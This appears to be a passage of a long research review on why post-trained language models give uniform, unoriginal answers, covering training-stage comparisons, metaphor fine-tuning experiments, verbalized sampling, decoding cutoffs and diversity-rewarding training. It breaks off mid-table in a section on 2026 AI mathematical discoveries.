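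Being predictable is a handicap in some games. West and Potts had each model play 500 ten-round games of rock paper scissors against a program that had access to the model's probabilities and always countered its most likely move. In a second game, the model hid in one of several places and the program searched the most likely place. A player who hid at random would win about 86% of the time.

| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | Rock paper scissors, % won minus % lost | Hide and seek, % won |
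|---|---|---|
| Base model | −15 | 76 |
| Tülu 3, SFT only | −21 | 53 |
| Tülu 3, DPO | −34 | 35 |
| Tülu 3, full recipe | −34 | 33 |
| Meta's chatbot | −50 | 31 |

SFT alone made the model more predictable in both games, and the version with DPO did worse again.

The poems are better evidence about originality than the two games, because neither game requires a good idea. The base model, Meta's chatbot and the full Tülu 3 model each wrote five four-line poems on each of four topics, and paid participants compared them in pairs. For each of the four topics, the base model wrote the poem ranked most original. Its winning poem about coffee begins "Adenosine wrapped in caffeine", while a chatbot's poem describes a "rich aroma" filling the air. The base model never wrote the poem ranked most pleasant, and it wrote the poem people liked best on only one topic.

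Four contests are a very small sample, and each winner was the best of a batch. The base model's typical poem ranked tenth or eleventh out of 15 for overall preference, so readers saw little value in most of its novelty. The ratings also suggest why post-training might remove originality. Preference correlated at 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality, so training on such preferences would reward poems for being pleasant but not for being original. This would add to any typicality bias.

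Studies that look only at preference training find a smaller effect. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, tested five pairs of models with 7 billion parameters. In most pairs, both models had been trained to follow instructions, but only one had also gone through preference training. They had each model play 150 people and name the colour it associated with each of 199 words, twice per word. They measured how far the variation between these simulated people differed from the variation within each one. Real people, who disagree with each other more than with themselves, scored 15.8.

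None of the models came close to that score. Preference training lowered it by about 0.5 on average, a statistically significant drop but a small one compared with the gap between the models and real people. A second test asked questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. There, preference training lowered the estimated probability that the simulated people held more than one concept of a word by about 0.08. For real people, that probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Murthy and colleagues left the only true base model in the study out of both results because it gave so many invalid answers. Their findings therefore concern only preference training, and most of the gap between these models and people existed before it.

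### What each stage removes

Peter West later co-wrote *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026), which questions whether post-training is the origin of the problem. The researchers put the 100 Infinity-Chat questions to two sizes each of Tülu 3 and OLMo 3, a fully open family of models. They collected 50 answers to every question after SFT, after DPO and after a final stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

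The answers were already similar after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Their average cosine similarity was 0.79 and 0.81 for the two OLMo models and 0.71 and 0.73 for the two Tülu models, compared with 0.81 to 0.84 for the finished versions. Nearly the same questions drew the most uniform answers after SFT as at the end of training.

For OLMo, this is good evidence that most of the similarity arises before preference training. The evidence is weaker for Tülu. Schaeffer and colleagues found that chatbot answers with different ideas typically score 0.70 to 0.72, so Tülu's answers after SFT may have been only slightly more alike than answers with different ideas. DPO then raised the average score by about 0.09. The comparison also leaves out the base models, which need special prompting to answer questions, so it can't show how much SFT itself changed the answers.

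*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* follows the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 from the base model onward, testing it on 15 tasks that include summaries, mathematics, code and stories. Of the model's two main finished versions, Think reasons at length before it answers, and Instruct answers directly.

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, made a similar comparison for the older OLMo 2, using stories. Their measure is the branching factor, the effective number of tokens the model is choosing between at each step:

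branching factor = exp(average entropy per token)

The branching factor is the effective number of options for the next token, calculated in the same way as the effective number of ideas. Across several families of models, post-training divided it by two to five. At the start of an answer, it could fall from 12 to 1.2, which leaves almost no choice of token.

| Model | Test | Drop at SFT | Drop at DPO |
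|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, Think | Variety of meaning, 15 tasks | 62% | 4% |
| OLMo 3 7B, Instruct | Variety of meaning, 15 tasks | 38% | 23% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Branching factor, stories | 42.3% | 20.5% |
| OLMo 2 13B | Branching factor, stories | 14.9% | 25.6% |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) narrowed the answers more than direct preference optimization (DPO) did in three of the four cases, but the proportions varied too much to attribute the narrowing to either stage alone. DPO removed little variety from the Think version's answers, probably because SFT had left little to remove.

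The answer also depends on the measure. In *Mind the Gap*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025) tested the same 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on stories and found that DPO narrowed the stories most, whereas Yang and colleagues had found that SFT narrowed answers most. The effect of DPO was clearest in how much of the range of human stories the model's stories covered. The two results may be compatible, because a model could lose many alternative wordings at SFT and still cover a wide range of stories until DPO.

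Some of the lost variety was in wrong answers. On one set of coding problems, less than 10% of the loss remained when the OLMo 3 researchers counted only correct answers, so post-training had mostly removed different wrong answers. On mathematics problems, 57 to 64% of the loss remained. Stories can't be checked for correctness, but an AI judge preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, even though their effective variety had fallen from 6.9 to about 2.6. AI judges are poor at rating creativity, so this preference is better evidence of competent writing than of originality.

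### Teaching a model only the format

Comparing training stages can show when answers become alike, but not where the most common answers come from. To investigate this, Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model themselves, using 950 general question-and-answer examples and 30 metaphors in the form "X is a Y". They left out metaphors about the five topics they planned to test (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) and any images likely to influence answers about those topics.

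The fine-tuned model then wrote 100 metaphors on each topic. It most often compared time to a river, nostalgia to a photograph, doubt to a shadow and language to a map. Its metaphors for hope were more varied. On average, the most common image for a topic appeared in 39% of the answers, although the examples had taught the model only the format of a metaphor. The researchers conclude that the base model already had these preferences and that fine-tuning revealed them.

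The researchers next added a single metaphor about each topic to the training data and started again from the base model. When the new metaphor used the topic's most common image, that image rose to 48 to 92% of the answers. When it used the sixth most common image, that image reached only 1 to 12%. The model did not pick up images from food, such as "Time is a sandwich made in the morning and eaten at noon", even after 14 passes through the training data. It picked up the sandwich image only when the training data contained five to seven copies of the example.

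In these runs, training adjusted a relatively small set of added parameters. A repeat that adjusted the whole model gave similar results:

| Topic and commonest image | Format only | With one example of that image | With one food image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time: river | 57% | 90% | 39% |
| Nostalgia: photograph | 79% | 75% | 32% |
| Doubt: shadow | 20% | 39% | 16% |
| Language: map | 31% | 59% | 18% |
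| Hope: seed | 30% | 60% | 26% |

All the percentages are for the most common image. The food images never appeared in the answers, but the most common image still became less frequent on every topic, and on nostalgia its share fell by more than half. Fortier and colleagues doubt that more varied fine-tuning data would solve the problem directly. Their figures suggest it might still help, since an unusual example may make the most common image less frequent even if the example's own image never appears in the answers, though chance could explain some of the smaller falls.

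SFT can introduce a preference as well as amplify an existing one. Five to seven sandwiches were enough to do so, and real training sets contain millions of examples, which can repeat a pattern far more often. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) fine-tuned three models on everyday dilemmas, such as choosing between the individual and the group, and always marked the same side as right. Early in the first pass through the data, the models were choosing that side on nearly all new questions, even where the base model had leaned the other way. The preference also appeared in free-form answers and on topics absent from the training.

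The two experiments differed in how strongly the examples favored one answer. Dierking and colleagues made every example favor the same option, and both options were reasonable answers that a base model could easily have given. In the other experiment, the sandwich was one odd example among nearly a thousand ordinary ones.

### Base models that answer like assistants

If the favourites are already in the base model, the right prompt should bring them out without further training. Fortier and colleagues tested this on three base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. A plain prompt, "Here is a metaphor about time", gave varied images, including a rubber band and a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of it, as a chatbot might, Llama 3.1 compared time to a river in 87% of its answers. OLMo 3 compared it to a thief in 85%, and Alibaba's Qwen3 did so in 76%.

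Time was again an extreme case. The most common image for nostalgia appeared in only 16 to 31% of the answers. The plain prompt also produced untidy text, and the researchers' program could not always pick out the image, so some of the measured variety comes from differences in format.

Giving Llama 3.1 three example metaphors worked in much the same way, and the variety of its answers depended on the examples. After three clichés, 82% of its metaphors for time compared it to a river and 17% to a thief. After three coherent but less conventional metaphors, only 27% compared it to a river, and the rest included 26 other images.

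Yang and colleagues found the same effect across whole answers. They had a large base model write, with a small chatbot supplying the next word whenever the base model was unsure. Most of the chatbot's words came near the start of an answer, and the base model's branching factor dropped quickly afterwards. This suggests that a few words in a chatbot's style are enough to move a base model into a narrow range of continuations it had already learned.

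### How both sets of results can be true

A base model has to infer what kind of text it is continuing. A line about a metaphor for time could come from a school worksheet, a novel, a blog or a song, each with its own conventions. The model's answers therefore vary both because the kind of text is uncertain and because there is variety within each kind.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives a 20% chance that the text is a helpful reply, and that rivers make up 85% of metaphors for time in helpful replies but 10% in all other text. The overall share of rivers is then 0.2 × 85% + 0.8 × 10%, or 25%. If the words "Sure! Happy to help." raise the chance of a helpful reply to 95%, the share becomes 0.95 × 85% + 0.05 × 10%, or about 81%, even though the percentages for each kind of text have not changed. Post-training could have much the same effect by making the model treat every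 prompt as a request to a helpful assistant. West and Potts would then be right that the chatbot gives narrower answers than the base model, and Fortier and colleagues would also be right that the base model had already learned the narrow answers.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the difference remains even when the prompt makes clear what both models should write. Peeperkorn and colleagues gave base and post-trained versions of five models the same Reddit story prompt, followed by the first 20 tokens of a story that a person had written for it. The base versions still wrote significantly more varied stories. The post-trained versions' stories were even more uniform in the usual chat format, so the format also affects variety. Part of the remaining difference may arise because a base model can continue 20 tokens in the style of many different authors.

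Post-training also changes which answer is most common. For Llama 3.1, the most common images for time and doubt were the same in the prompted base model and after the researchers' own fine-tuning, but those for the other three topics changed. The image for language, for example, changed from a bridge to a map. If fine-tuning only revealed a single existing preference, the most common image should not change. The researchers suggest that a base model has several competing preferences and that different prompts or training data bring out different ones. That explanation fits the results better than their stronger claim that convergence begins before post-training and is only revealed by it.

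The metaphor experiments cover only five topics, and all the fine-tuning used one small model with a training set far smaller than a commercial developer's. Large commercial models may behave differently. The researchers also wrote the 30 format examples with Claude, so the model may have picked up a chatbot's preferences from them as well as the format. And a preference for river metaphors is weak evidence of how a model would advise a manufacturer about automation.

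### Whether safety tuning is to blame

Comparing the base and chat versions of Llama 2 doesn't isolate the effect of safety tuning, because the two differ in everything Meta did after pretraining, including teaching the model to hold a conversation. Mohammadi's paper, subtitled "The Price of Debiasing Language Models", nevertheless presents lost creativity as a side effect of making models less biased and toxic, which is close to the popular complaint that safety tuning made chatbots bland.

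To test properly whether safety training narrows the answers, researchers would train two chatbots from the same base model on the same fine-tuning and preference data, except that they would remove the refusals and the comparisons about harm from one chatbot's data. They would then compare the two chatbots' answers to harmless open-ended questions. No such experiment seems to have been published. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) calls how to make AI safe without making it homogeneous an "understudied" question.

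Developers could test whether safety training narrows a chatbot's answers by comparing it with a version trained without it. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o whose post-training data contained no refusals of safety-related requests, and which then learned to answer every request. The researchers used it to study whether training on wrong answers makes a model misbehave more generally, and found that safety training made no meaningful difference to that. They did not report how original or varied its answers were. Removing the safeguards from a finished chatbot is a worse test, because the training that removes them can change the model in other ways. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025), further fine-tuning removed safeguards as a side effect but also gave the model new text to imitate, so a change in variety could come from the lost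 safeguards or the new text.

Other results show that answers can narrow without safety tuning. The base models that compared time to a river or a thief had no post-training. In OLMo 3 Instruct, the RLVR stage reduced variety on a set of school mathematics problems by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's variety. A preference for the number 7 also has no obvious connection with harm.

Safety tuning may still narrow answers further, particularly on sensitive subjects. People's concepts of politicians vary more than their concepts of animals, but the models that Murthy and colleagues tested mostly showed no such difference. The researchers speculate that developers may target political topics more heavily. OLMo 3 Think lost 78% of its variety on a set of questions about values and controversies, compared with 62% on average. Caution could explain the larger loss, but the OLMo 3 researchers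 blame the narrow source of the fine-tuning data, and their experiment can't separate the two explanations.

In the dilemmas experiment, the effect of one-sided training spread to topics that the training had not covered. Training models to refuse and hedge could affect their harmless advice in the same way. This remains a hypothesis, because Dierking and colleagues trained on cultural values rather than safety.

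### Learning from other chatbots

Another explanation is that chatbots sound alike because they train on each other's output, which can happen by accident. Suppose someone posts a conversation in which a chatbot, asked for a joke, tells one about atoms. Later models train on that page and learn that this is the joke a chatbot tells. As more people post their conversations, base models learn the joke as the most likely reply, before any post-training.

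Developers also deliberately fine-tune one model on another's answers. OLMo 3 Think learned from about 2.3 million worked answers by two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and supervised fine-tuning on these removed 62% of the variety in its own answers. The Instruct version started from that narrowed model and learned from the answers of several other models, including GPT-4. It typically recovered about 40% of the lost variety. This is good evidence that it matters which models supply the answers, but some of the recovery could come from retraining a narrowed model on any new data.

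Using more teachers did not preserve more variety by the end of training. After DPO and RLVR, the Instruct version kept 34% of the base model's variety and the Think version kept 38%. Similarly, *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* reports that fine-tuning on text from several models kept the wording more varied than fine-tuning on text from one, but had less effect on the range of meanings. If the teachers all tend to choose the river, adding another will mostly add new ways of describing it.

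Copying earlier chatbots could explain why rival companies' chatbots give the same answer, and why a base model needs only a cheerful opening to behave like an assistant. Qwen3 needed the least prompting to converge. Fortier and colleagues think this may be because its pretraining data contained more assistant-style text. They did not examine that data, so they can't say whether the base models learned their favourite answers from people or from earlier chatbots.

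Copying from other chatbots is less convincing as the original source of these answers. People used the river metaphor and favored the number 7 long before chatbots existed, so a model could learn both habits directly from human text. Companies that train on similar human text and hire judges with similar tastes could also arrive at the same answers independently. Researchers could test these explanations by repeating the "Happy to help" experiment on a base model trained only on text from before chatbots became common. If that model also compared time to a river nearly nine times in ten, copying could not be the reason.

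## Attempts to draw more original answers from the same models

A chatbot may give a dull answer because it has no better one, or because its default behaviour hides better ones. Changing the settings or the prompt can help show which is true. If the model then produces better ideas without being retrained, it must have been able to produce them all along. Retraining is a weaker test because it can add new ideas as well as uncover existing ones. However, most experiments measure only how varied the answers become, and extra variety doesn't help if the extra answers are bad.

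### Raising the temperature

The simplest attempt is to raise the temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely. This soon produces nonsense, because far more unlikely tokens are bad than good. Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 90%, nine other sensible tokens 1% each, and 10,000 nonsensical tokens the remaining 1% between them. At a temperature of 1.5, the nine sensible alternatives rise from 9% to about 18%, but the nonsensical tokens rise from 1% to about 43%.

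*Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that real models have tails like this. At one point in a story by Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B, the researchers tried next tokens ranked as low as 80,000th, let the model finish the story from there, and had another model judge whether the result made sense. Good and bad tokens were mixed far down the ranking. The risk of choosing a bad token also builds up over a long answer. If 1% of tokens are nonsensical, only about 5% of 300-token answers will contain none.

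In *Before and After Temperature*, Parupudi, Ponnada and colleagues (2026) had a small Llama 3.1 chatbot answer 500 creative prompts at temperatures of 0.3, 0.8 and 1.5. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro then ranked the three answers to each prompt by creativity, and were told to mark down incoherent text. They put the answer at 1.5 last in 999 of 1,000 rankings. Three of the researchers ranked the answers to 150 prompts without knowing the temperatures, and nearly always agreed. They hardly distinguished between 0.3 and 0.8. For this model, then, raising the temperature made little difference to the creativity of a single answer until it was high enough to make the answer much worse.

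A high temperature can also change the answers too little. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) tested each model 40 times on the Divergent Association Task, which asks for ten unrelated words. Even at a temperature of 2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each repeated the same words in nearly all their lists; GPT-5.4 often gave "quasar", for example. Post-training probably contributes to this repetition. Across five open models, instruction tuning raised the average score on the task from 77.4 to 81.4 but cut the number of different words in 40 lists from 296 to 97.

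### Cutting off the unlikely tokens

Newer decoding methods are designed to keep good unlikely tokens and discard bad ones. *Beyond Truncation* (2026) compares top-p and min-p, the two cutoffs from the Artificial Hivemind study, on a test with checkable answers. As the temperature rose from 1 to 2, accuracy fell from 85% to 19% with top-p, but only from 86% to 66% with min-p. Top-p's wording was far more varied at the highest temperature, presumably because so much of it was wrong or meaningless.

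*Top-H Decoding* (2025) proposes a cutoff that limits how uncertain the choice of each token can be. GPT-4o rated its texts as more creative and coherent than those from min-p, and top-p did worst as the temperature rose. But AI judges are unreliable on creativity, so the coherence result is more convincing.

Schaeffer and colleagues cite a reanalysis of human ratings that the developers of min-p, a sampling method, had collected. It found that min-p had no advantage over ordinary sampling in quality, diversity or the balance between them. The Artificial Hivemind study tried min-p, found that the answers stayed alike, and concluded that developers would have to change how they train models. But if min-p doesn't increase diversity, its failure is weak evidence that other ways of using the same model would fail too.

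Banayeeanzade and colleagues give a more general reason to expect little from cutoffs. They prove that when good and bad tokens are mixed in the ranking, any cutoff must either let in bad tokens or lose good ones, and the losses multiply. If a cutoff that keeps out nonsense also removes a tenth of the good continuations at each of 50 points in an answer, only about 0.5% of the good answers remain possible. They also found that larger models ranked tokens slightly better, but not by enough to solve the problem.

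Other methods change the probabilities instead of cutting them off. *GENIE* (2026) describes conformative decoding, which mixes a chatbot's probabilities with those of its base model, so that the chatbot keeps the text sound while the base model adds variety. *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation* (Du and Tanaka-Ishii, 2026) describes a method that weakens self-reinforcing patterns in the model's internal state as it writes. This stops a text from repeating itself, which is a different fault from giving every user the same answer.

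### Verbalized sampling

Zhang and colleagues asked Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT for a joke about coffee, and all three told the same one. The researchers had proposed that such repetition arises because human judges prefer familiar text, and they developed a prompting method to reduce the repetition. A request for one joke produces the most typical joke. They reasoned that asking for several jokes with their probabilities should instead produce a typical range of jokes, closer to what the base model learned.

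The method, verbalized sampling, has three steps:

1. Ask for several answers in one reply, usually five, and have the model write an estimated probability beside each.
2. To get less common answers, set a limit on the probability, such as 10%.
3. Pick one of the answers, or ask for five more.

A user might write: "Give me five plots for a story about a bear. Beside each, estimate how likely you would be to choose it, and leave out any above 10%." The model writes these probabilities as text, and the software doesn't use them to choose tokens.

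In one test, the model had to continue a story from the words "Without a goodbye". With an ordinary prompt, it wrote three stories about a woman called Elara who vanishes and leaves her side of the bed cold. With verbalized sampling, it wrote one about a friend who emails to say he is moving to Patagonia, one about the last star in the universe going out, and one about a DJ who collapses mid-song. The researchers chose this example, so it probably overstates how well the method works.

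Verbalized sampling produced poems, stories and jokes that were 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as those from direct prompting, by a measure based on cosine similarity. Zhang and colleagues also paid people to rate pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Average rating of variety | One text per request | List of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
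| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking for a list of five produced more than 90% of the improvement. For stories, asking for a list without probabilities made almost no difference, and nearly all the improvement came from asking for probabilities.

The evidence on quality is weaker. The paper's summary of results reports a 25.7% improvement in human evaluation scores, but people rated only variety, and that figure matches the rise in variety for poems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rather than poets or comedians, judged the quality of the new poems and jokes. The basic method lowered the quality scores somewhat, especially for smaller models, while a version that first asked the model to think step by step raised them for larger ones.

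A separate experiment is better evidence that the extra variety was useful, because it didn't depend on anyone's taste. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote 1,000 mathematics problems, and the researchers trained small models on them. Without this training, the small models solved an average of 32.8% of the problems in standard tests. Training on problems from direct prompting lowered the average to 30.6%, while problems from lists raised it to 34.3% and problems from verbalized sampling raised it to 36.1%.

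Verbalized sampling also shows how much variety survives post-training. On the poem task, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model had a diversity score of 45.4%. After DPO, the Tülu 3 chatbot made from it scored 10.8% when asked directly, but about 30% with verbalized sampling, without any change to its parameters.

Answers that vary in this way are not necessarily original. When Claude Sonnet 4 was asked to name US states and give a probability for each, its average probabilities closely matched how often each state appears in a large collection of web text. The method is meant to recover what the base model learned, and here it succeeded. But a perfect copy of what people usually write would still consist mostly of common ideas, so a user who wants an unusual one has to ask for low-probability answers and then judge the results.

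### Where verbalized sampling falls short

Other researchers have found smaller benefits. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) asked models for as many correct answers as possible to simple questions. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 93% of the possibilities when the prompt just asked for all of them, and 78% with the original verbalized sampling prompt, which also asks for probabilities. Llama 8B did about equally well with either prompt. For questions like these, estimating probabilities seems to add nothing to a plain request for a list.

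The best prompt also depends on the task. *Gacha Decoding* (2026) measures the effective number of different answers among 128 replies from OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B, counting only replies that pass a quality check.

| Effective number of acceptable answers | Infinity-Chat questions | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed in the prompt | 3.4 | 5.1 |
| Different personas | 4.6 | 6.7 |
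| Verbalized sampling | 6.1 | 4.5 |
| Plain list | 7.6 | 1.9 |
| Gacha decoding | 10.1 | 9.4 |

Gacha decoding, the paper's own method, makes random choices outside the model and gives them to it as instructions. It worked almost as well when the software always took the most likely token. In that setting, the score for verbalized sampling on creative writing fell from 4.5 to 0.7 because many replies turned into nonsense. This suggests that models are better at carrying out an unusual choice than at making one. *Interrupting the Loop* (2026) reports a similar result for base models, whose text seemed more surprising to judges when an outside program changed the subject at regular intervals.

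### Asking for an original answer

Many users tell the chatbot to be original. Schaeffer and colleagues tested five such requests on the same 12 metaphor topics and 15 models as before, with 50 answers from each model. The mildest request only added the word "creative". In another, they told the model to work out which metaphor most language models would choose and then pick something else. In the most effective one, they told the model that it was a poet known for startling images.

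All five requests raised most of the measures of diversity. The poet prompt increased the effective number of dimensions that the answers' vectors used from 17 to 29 within a single model, and from 44 to 120 across all the models together. Length can't explain this, because the poet prompt produced the shortest answers.

The effect on ideas was less clear. A language model labelled the main idea in a sample of the answers. Among those it could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% under the strongest prompts. But the model couldn't classify 39 to 45% of the answers to these prompts, compared with 20% before. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance. Schaeffer and colleagues didn't test whether the answers were good, so a hard-to-classify answer might have been a fresh metaphor or a muddled one.

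These results are good evidence that chatbot answers can be made more varied without retraining, but they are not evidence that telling a chatbot to be original works.

In *IDEAFix*, Carichon, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tried more elaborate prompts on practical problems. They wrote 81 briefs, such as designing an irrigation system or promoting diversity in a university, and varied each one by adding ordinary or surprising adjectives. Five models then listed solutions under 25 prompts. Two of the prompts were plain requests, and most of the others guided the model through methods that people use to escape familiar ideas, such as brainstorming. A few were designed for AI, including one that had the model list ideas, sort them into categories, and then come up with ideas that fit none of them.

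Simple prompts could make individual ideas more novel, but different models' ideas remained alike. Qwen's ideas were on average the furthest from those that plain prompts produced, but they were also the most similar to each other. A prompt can therefore make all of a model's answers more unusual without making them more varied.

The study measured novelty by the distance between vectors, and no person judged the ideas. An unworkable idea, such as an irrigation system that couldn't carry water, might therefore score very well. Carichon and colleagues acknowledge that their measures cover only the generation of ideas, not whether anyone would want to use them.

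### Training that keeps minority answers

Preference training makes rare answers rarer partly because of the penalty for drifting from the reference model. Slocum and colleagues point out that this penalty does two jobs. It keeps the model close to the reference model, and it rewards variety. Standard training gives both jobs the same weight, β. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, keeps β for closeness but gives variety its own weight, τ. The ideal solution becomes

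p*(y) ∝ p₀(y)^(β/τ) × exp(r(y)/τ)

When τ equals β, this is ordinary preference training. A larger τ reduces the effect of reward differences and makes the reference model's rare answers more common.

When judges split 80 to 20 between two answers that the reference model gives equally often, ordinary training almost eliminates the minority's answer. If τ is 0.5, the judges' 4 to 1 odds become 4², or 16 to 1, and the model gives the majority's answer 94% of the time. If τ is 1, it gives that answer 80% of the time, matching the judges. But it also repeats their mistakes as often as they make them, so Slocum and colleagues recommend a value in between.

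The ratio τ/β works like a temperature for whole answers. Raising the ordinary temperature, which applies to each token, gives a story a new chance to break down into nonsense at every word. Raising τ/β avoids this problem because a story that breaks down is extremely improbable as a whole and remains less likely than any good story.

Researchers tested Soft Preference Learning on a small Mistral model that wrote two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative. After DPO, the doctor was called Amelia in both published examples, and the relative was her father. Raising the temperature to 1.4 changed the relative but made one story end in fragments of computer code. Soft Preference Learning produced readable stories with different doctors and relatives. These were still sentimental scenes about a sick relative, so they were more varied but not noticeably more original.

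### Rewarding new answers directly

Developers can also reward a model for giving answers that differ from its usual ones. Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Priming*, argue that this is partly self-defeating, because rewarding a successful new answer makes the same answer more likely next time. They therefore left the answering model unchanged and trained a second model to write a short hint for each request. They rewarded this second model according to how good, unusual and varied the resulting answers were.

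They compared this with two ways of training the answering model itself, using 100 open-ended prompts and 64 answers to each. All versions started from Qwen3-8B, and a larger Qwen model judged quality.

| Method | Quality out of 100 | Distinct answers | Answers that were distinct, good and unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90.5 | 18.1 | not applicable |
| Trained to give answers far apart in meaning | 77.3 | 33.4 | 7.6 |
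| Trained to give answers unlike most others | 88.4 | 28.1 | 16.4 |
| Original model with trained hints | 85.7 | 45.3 | 22.8 |

The first kind of direct training produced very short answers and lowered quality the most. Giving it eight times as many practice answers per prompt lowered quality further, to 69, and distinct answers to 24.5. The hints lowered quality by about five points. They also worked on four commercial models not used in the training, which gave 4.5 to 10 times as many distinct answers with slightly higher quality scores.

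These results are weaker evidence than they seem that the unchanged models already had the ideas, because some of the ideas came from the hints. In one example, the model had to describe the first thing a time traveller notices. The hint was to choose an object that shouldn't exist in that era, such as a carved wooden tablet glowing with blue light. The model described a carved obsidian tablet with glowing strands of metal, so most of what was new came from the hint.

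"Unusual" also meant only that an answer differed from 64 ordinary answers by the same model. Albalak and colleagues chose this standard because it is very hard to check whether an idea is new to everyone, but it means that a cliché counts as unusual if Qwen doesn't use it.

Other methods train the model to vary its answers in ways that users can control. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains a model to give a different kind of answer for each of a set of special tokens. *PRISM* (2026) adds a similar control before reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, so that the model keeps trying different solutions. This could matter more for originality than a wider choice of metaphors, because a program can check which unusual solutions work.

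### Fine-tuning on what people wrote

Supervised fine-tuning made answers less varied in most models that researchers have followed through training, but it can also make them more varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* measures the chance that two independent answers to the same question match, then divides the model's figure by the human one. A ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective choices as people do, and a ratio below 1 means its answers vary too much.

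The researchers fine-tuned four small chatbots on people's answers to three large social surveys. Before fine-tuning, three of the four had typical ratios of 1.6 to 2.9. With enough human answers, all four came close to 1. The researchers repeated the experiment with people's solutions to programming problems, comparing the programs' structure instead of looking for exact matches. The ratios started between 0.74 and 1.64, so some models were too varied and others not varied enough. Fine-tuning moved both kinds towards the human level.

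The paper also proves that the model's chance of a match and the human chance differ by at most the square root of the KL divergence between the human answers and the model's. If the divergence is 0.01, for example, the two chances differ by at most 0.1. A model that predicts people's answers well enough must therefore give answers that vary about as much as theirs.

This is compatible with the finding that fine-tuning narrows the range of chatbots' answers, because the effect depends on whose answers the model learns from. A model that learns from thousands of survey respondents comes to vary as they do, while one that learns from other chatbots picks up their narrower range. But a model can match people's variety without being original. Most survey answers are ordinary, so a model that reproduces them faithfully will also give mostly ordinary answers.

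### Fiction in the style of one author

Expert readers took part in one of the few tests that compare prompting with fine-tuning, reported in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025). The researchers asked graduates and students of leading American creative writing programmes to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same instructions with some examples. They also fine-tuned ChatGPT on the complete works of 30 of these authors, separately for each one.

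Readers then compared a human passage with an AI one without knowing which was which. They included 28 writers from the same programmes, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated members of the public. The study reports its results as odds ratios, which imply these percentages:

| How often readers chose the AI passage as better written | Expert readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
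| Prompted models | about 27% | about 57% |
| Model fine-tuned on the author | 58% | 70% |

Fine-tuned models satisfied the experts, but models prompted with instructions and examples did not. The experts also judged the fine-tuned model's passage closer to the author's style 74% of the time. An AI detector identified 97% of the prompted passages and only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. This seems to be partly because fine-tuning removed habits such as frequent clichés. Fine-tuning typically cost about $81 per author, and results were no better for authors with more published work.

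The general readers slightly preferred the prompted models' writing, but the experts clearly disliked it. This is consistent with the idea that training on ordinary people's preferences produced a style that experts find stale. But the general readers hardly agreed with each other, and nobody traced the models' style to that training.

Chakrabarty and colleagues asked about quality and style, not originality. The instructions already specified the content of each passage, and the task was to imitate another writer's style. A model that imitates Rushdie convincingly avoids the usual chatbot style, but only by copying another existing style. The human writers also had to imitate, which may not be what they do best.

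### What the attempts imply about causes

Unchanged models can give much more varied answers than they normally do, so their default answers must leave out some of what they learned. This fits the experiments in which a few words of prompting led a base model to produce different images. The added variety also makes safety tuning a less likely explanation for the sameness, since Zhang and colleagues report that verbalized sampling restored at least some of it without making models less safe.

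The models' default behavior can't be the only cause, because prompts did much less to make different models unlike each other. If each model had its own unusual ideas and just didn't produce them by default, better prompts should have made the models less alike. Their continued similarity suggests that they share many of the same unusual ideas, perhaps because they learned from the same text or from each other.

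It is still unclear whether the hidden answers include many original ones. People rated the variety of the answers produced by verbalized sampling but not their quality, and the largest tests of prompts asking for originality had no human judges. The fiction study did use experts, and the prompted models lost. A fair test would have specialists blindly compare a chatbot's usual answer with the best of 50 varied ones. It would also have to check whether the chatbot could pick out the best answer itself. If it could, better prompting might be enough to fix the lack of originality. If only a specialist could, most users would never see that answer, even though the model can produce it.

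## What AI systems have discovered, and how original experts find it

The experiments with prompts left it unclear whether language models can give many original answers, but there is much less doubt in mathematics. During 2026, AI systems settled problems that specialists had worked on for decades. Any one of these results would have answered the critics who said in early 2025 that models had discovered nothing.

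The journalist Kai Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, dates the start of this run of results to May, when OpenAI announced that a model had resolved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among a set of points. At least one larger result followed every month from September.

| 2026 | Problem | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
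| May | Erdős's unit distance conjecture | False |
| September | Navier–Stokes problem, on the equations of fluid flow | The equations can break down |
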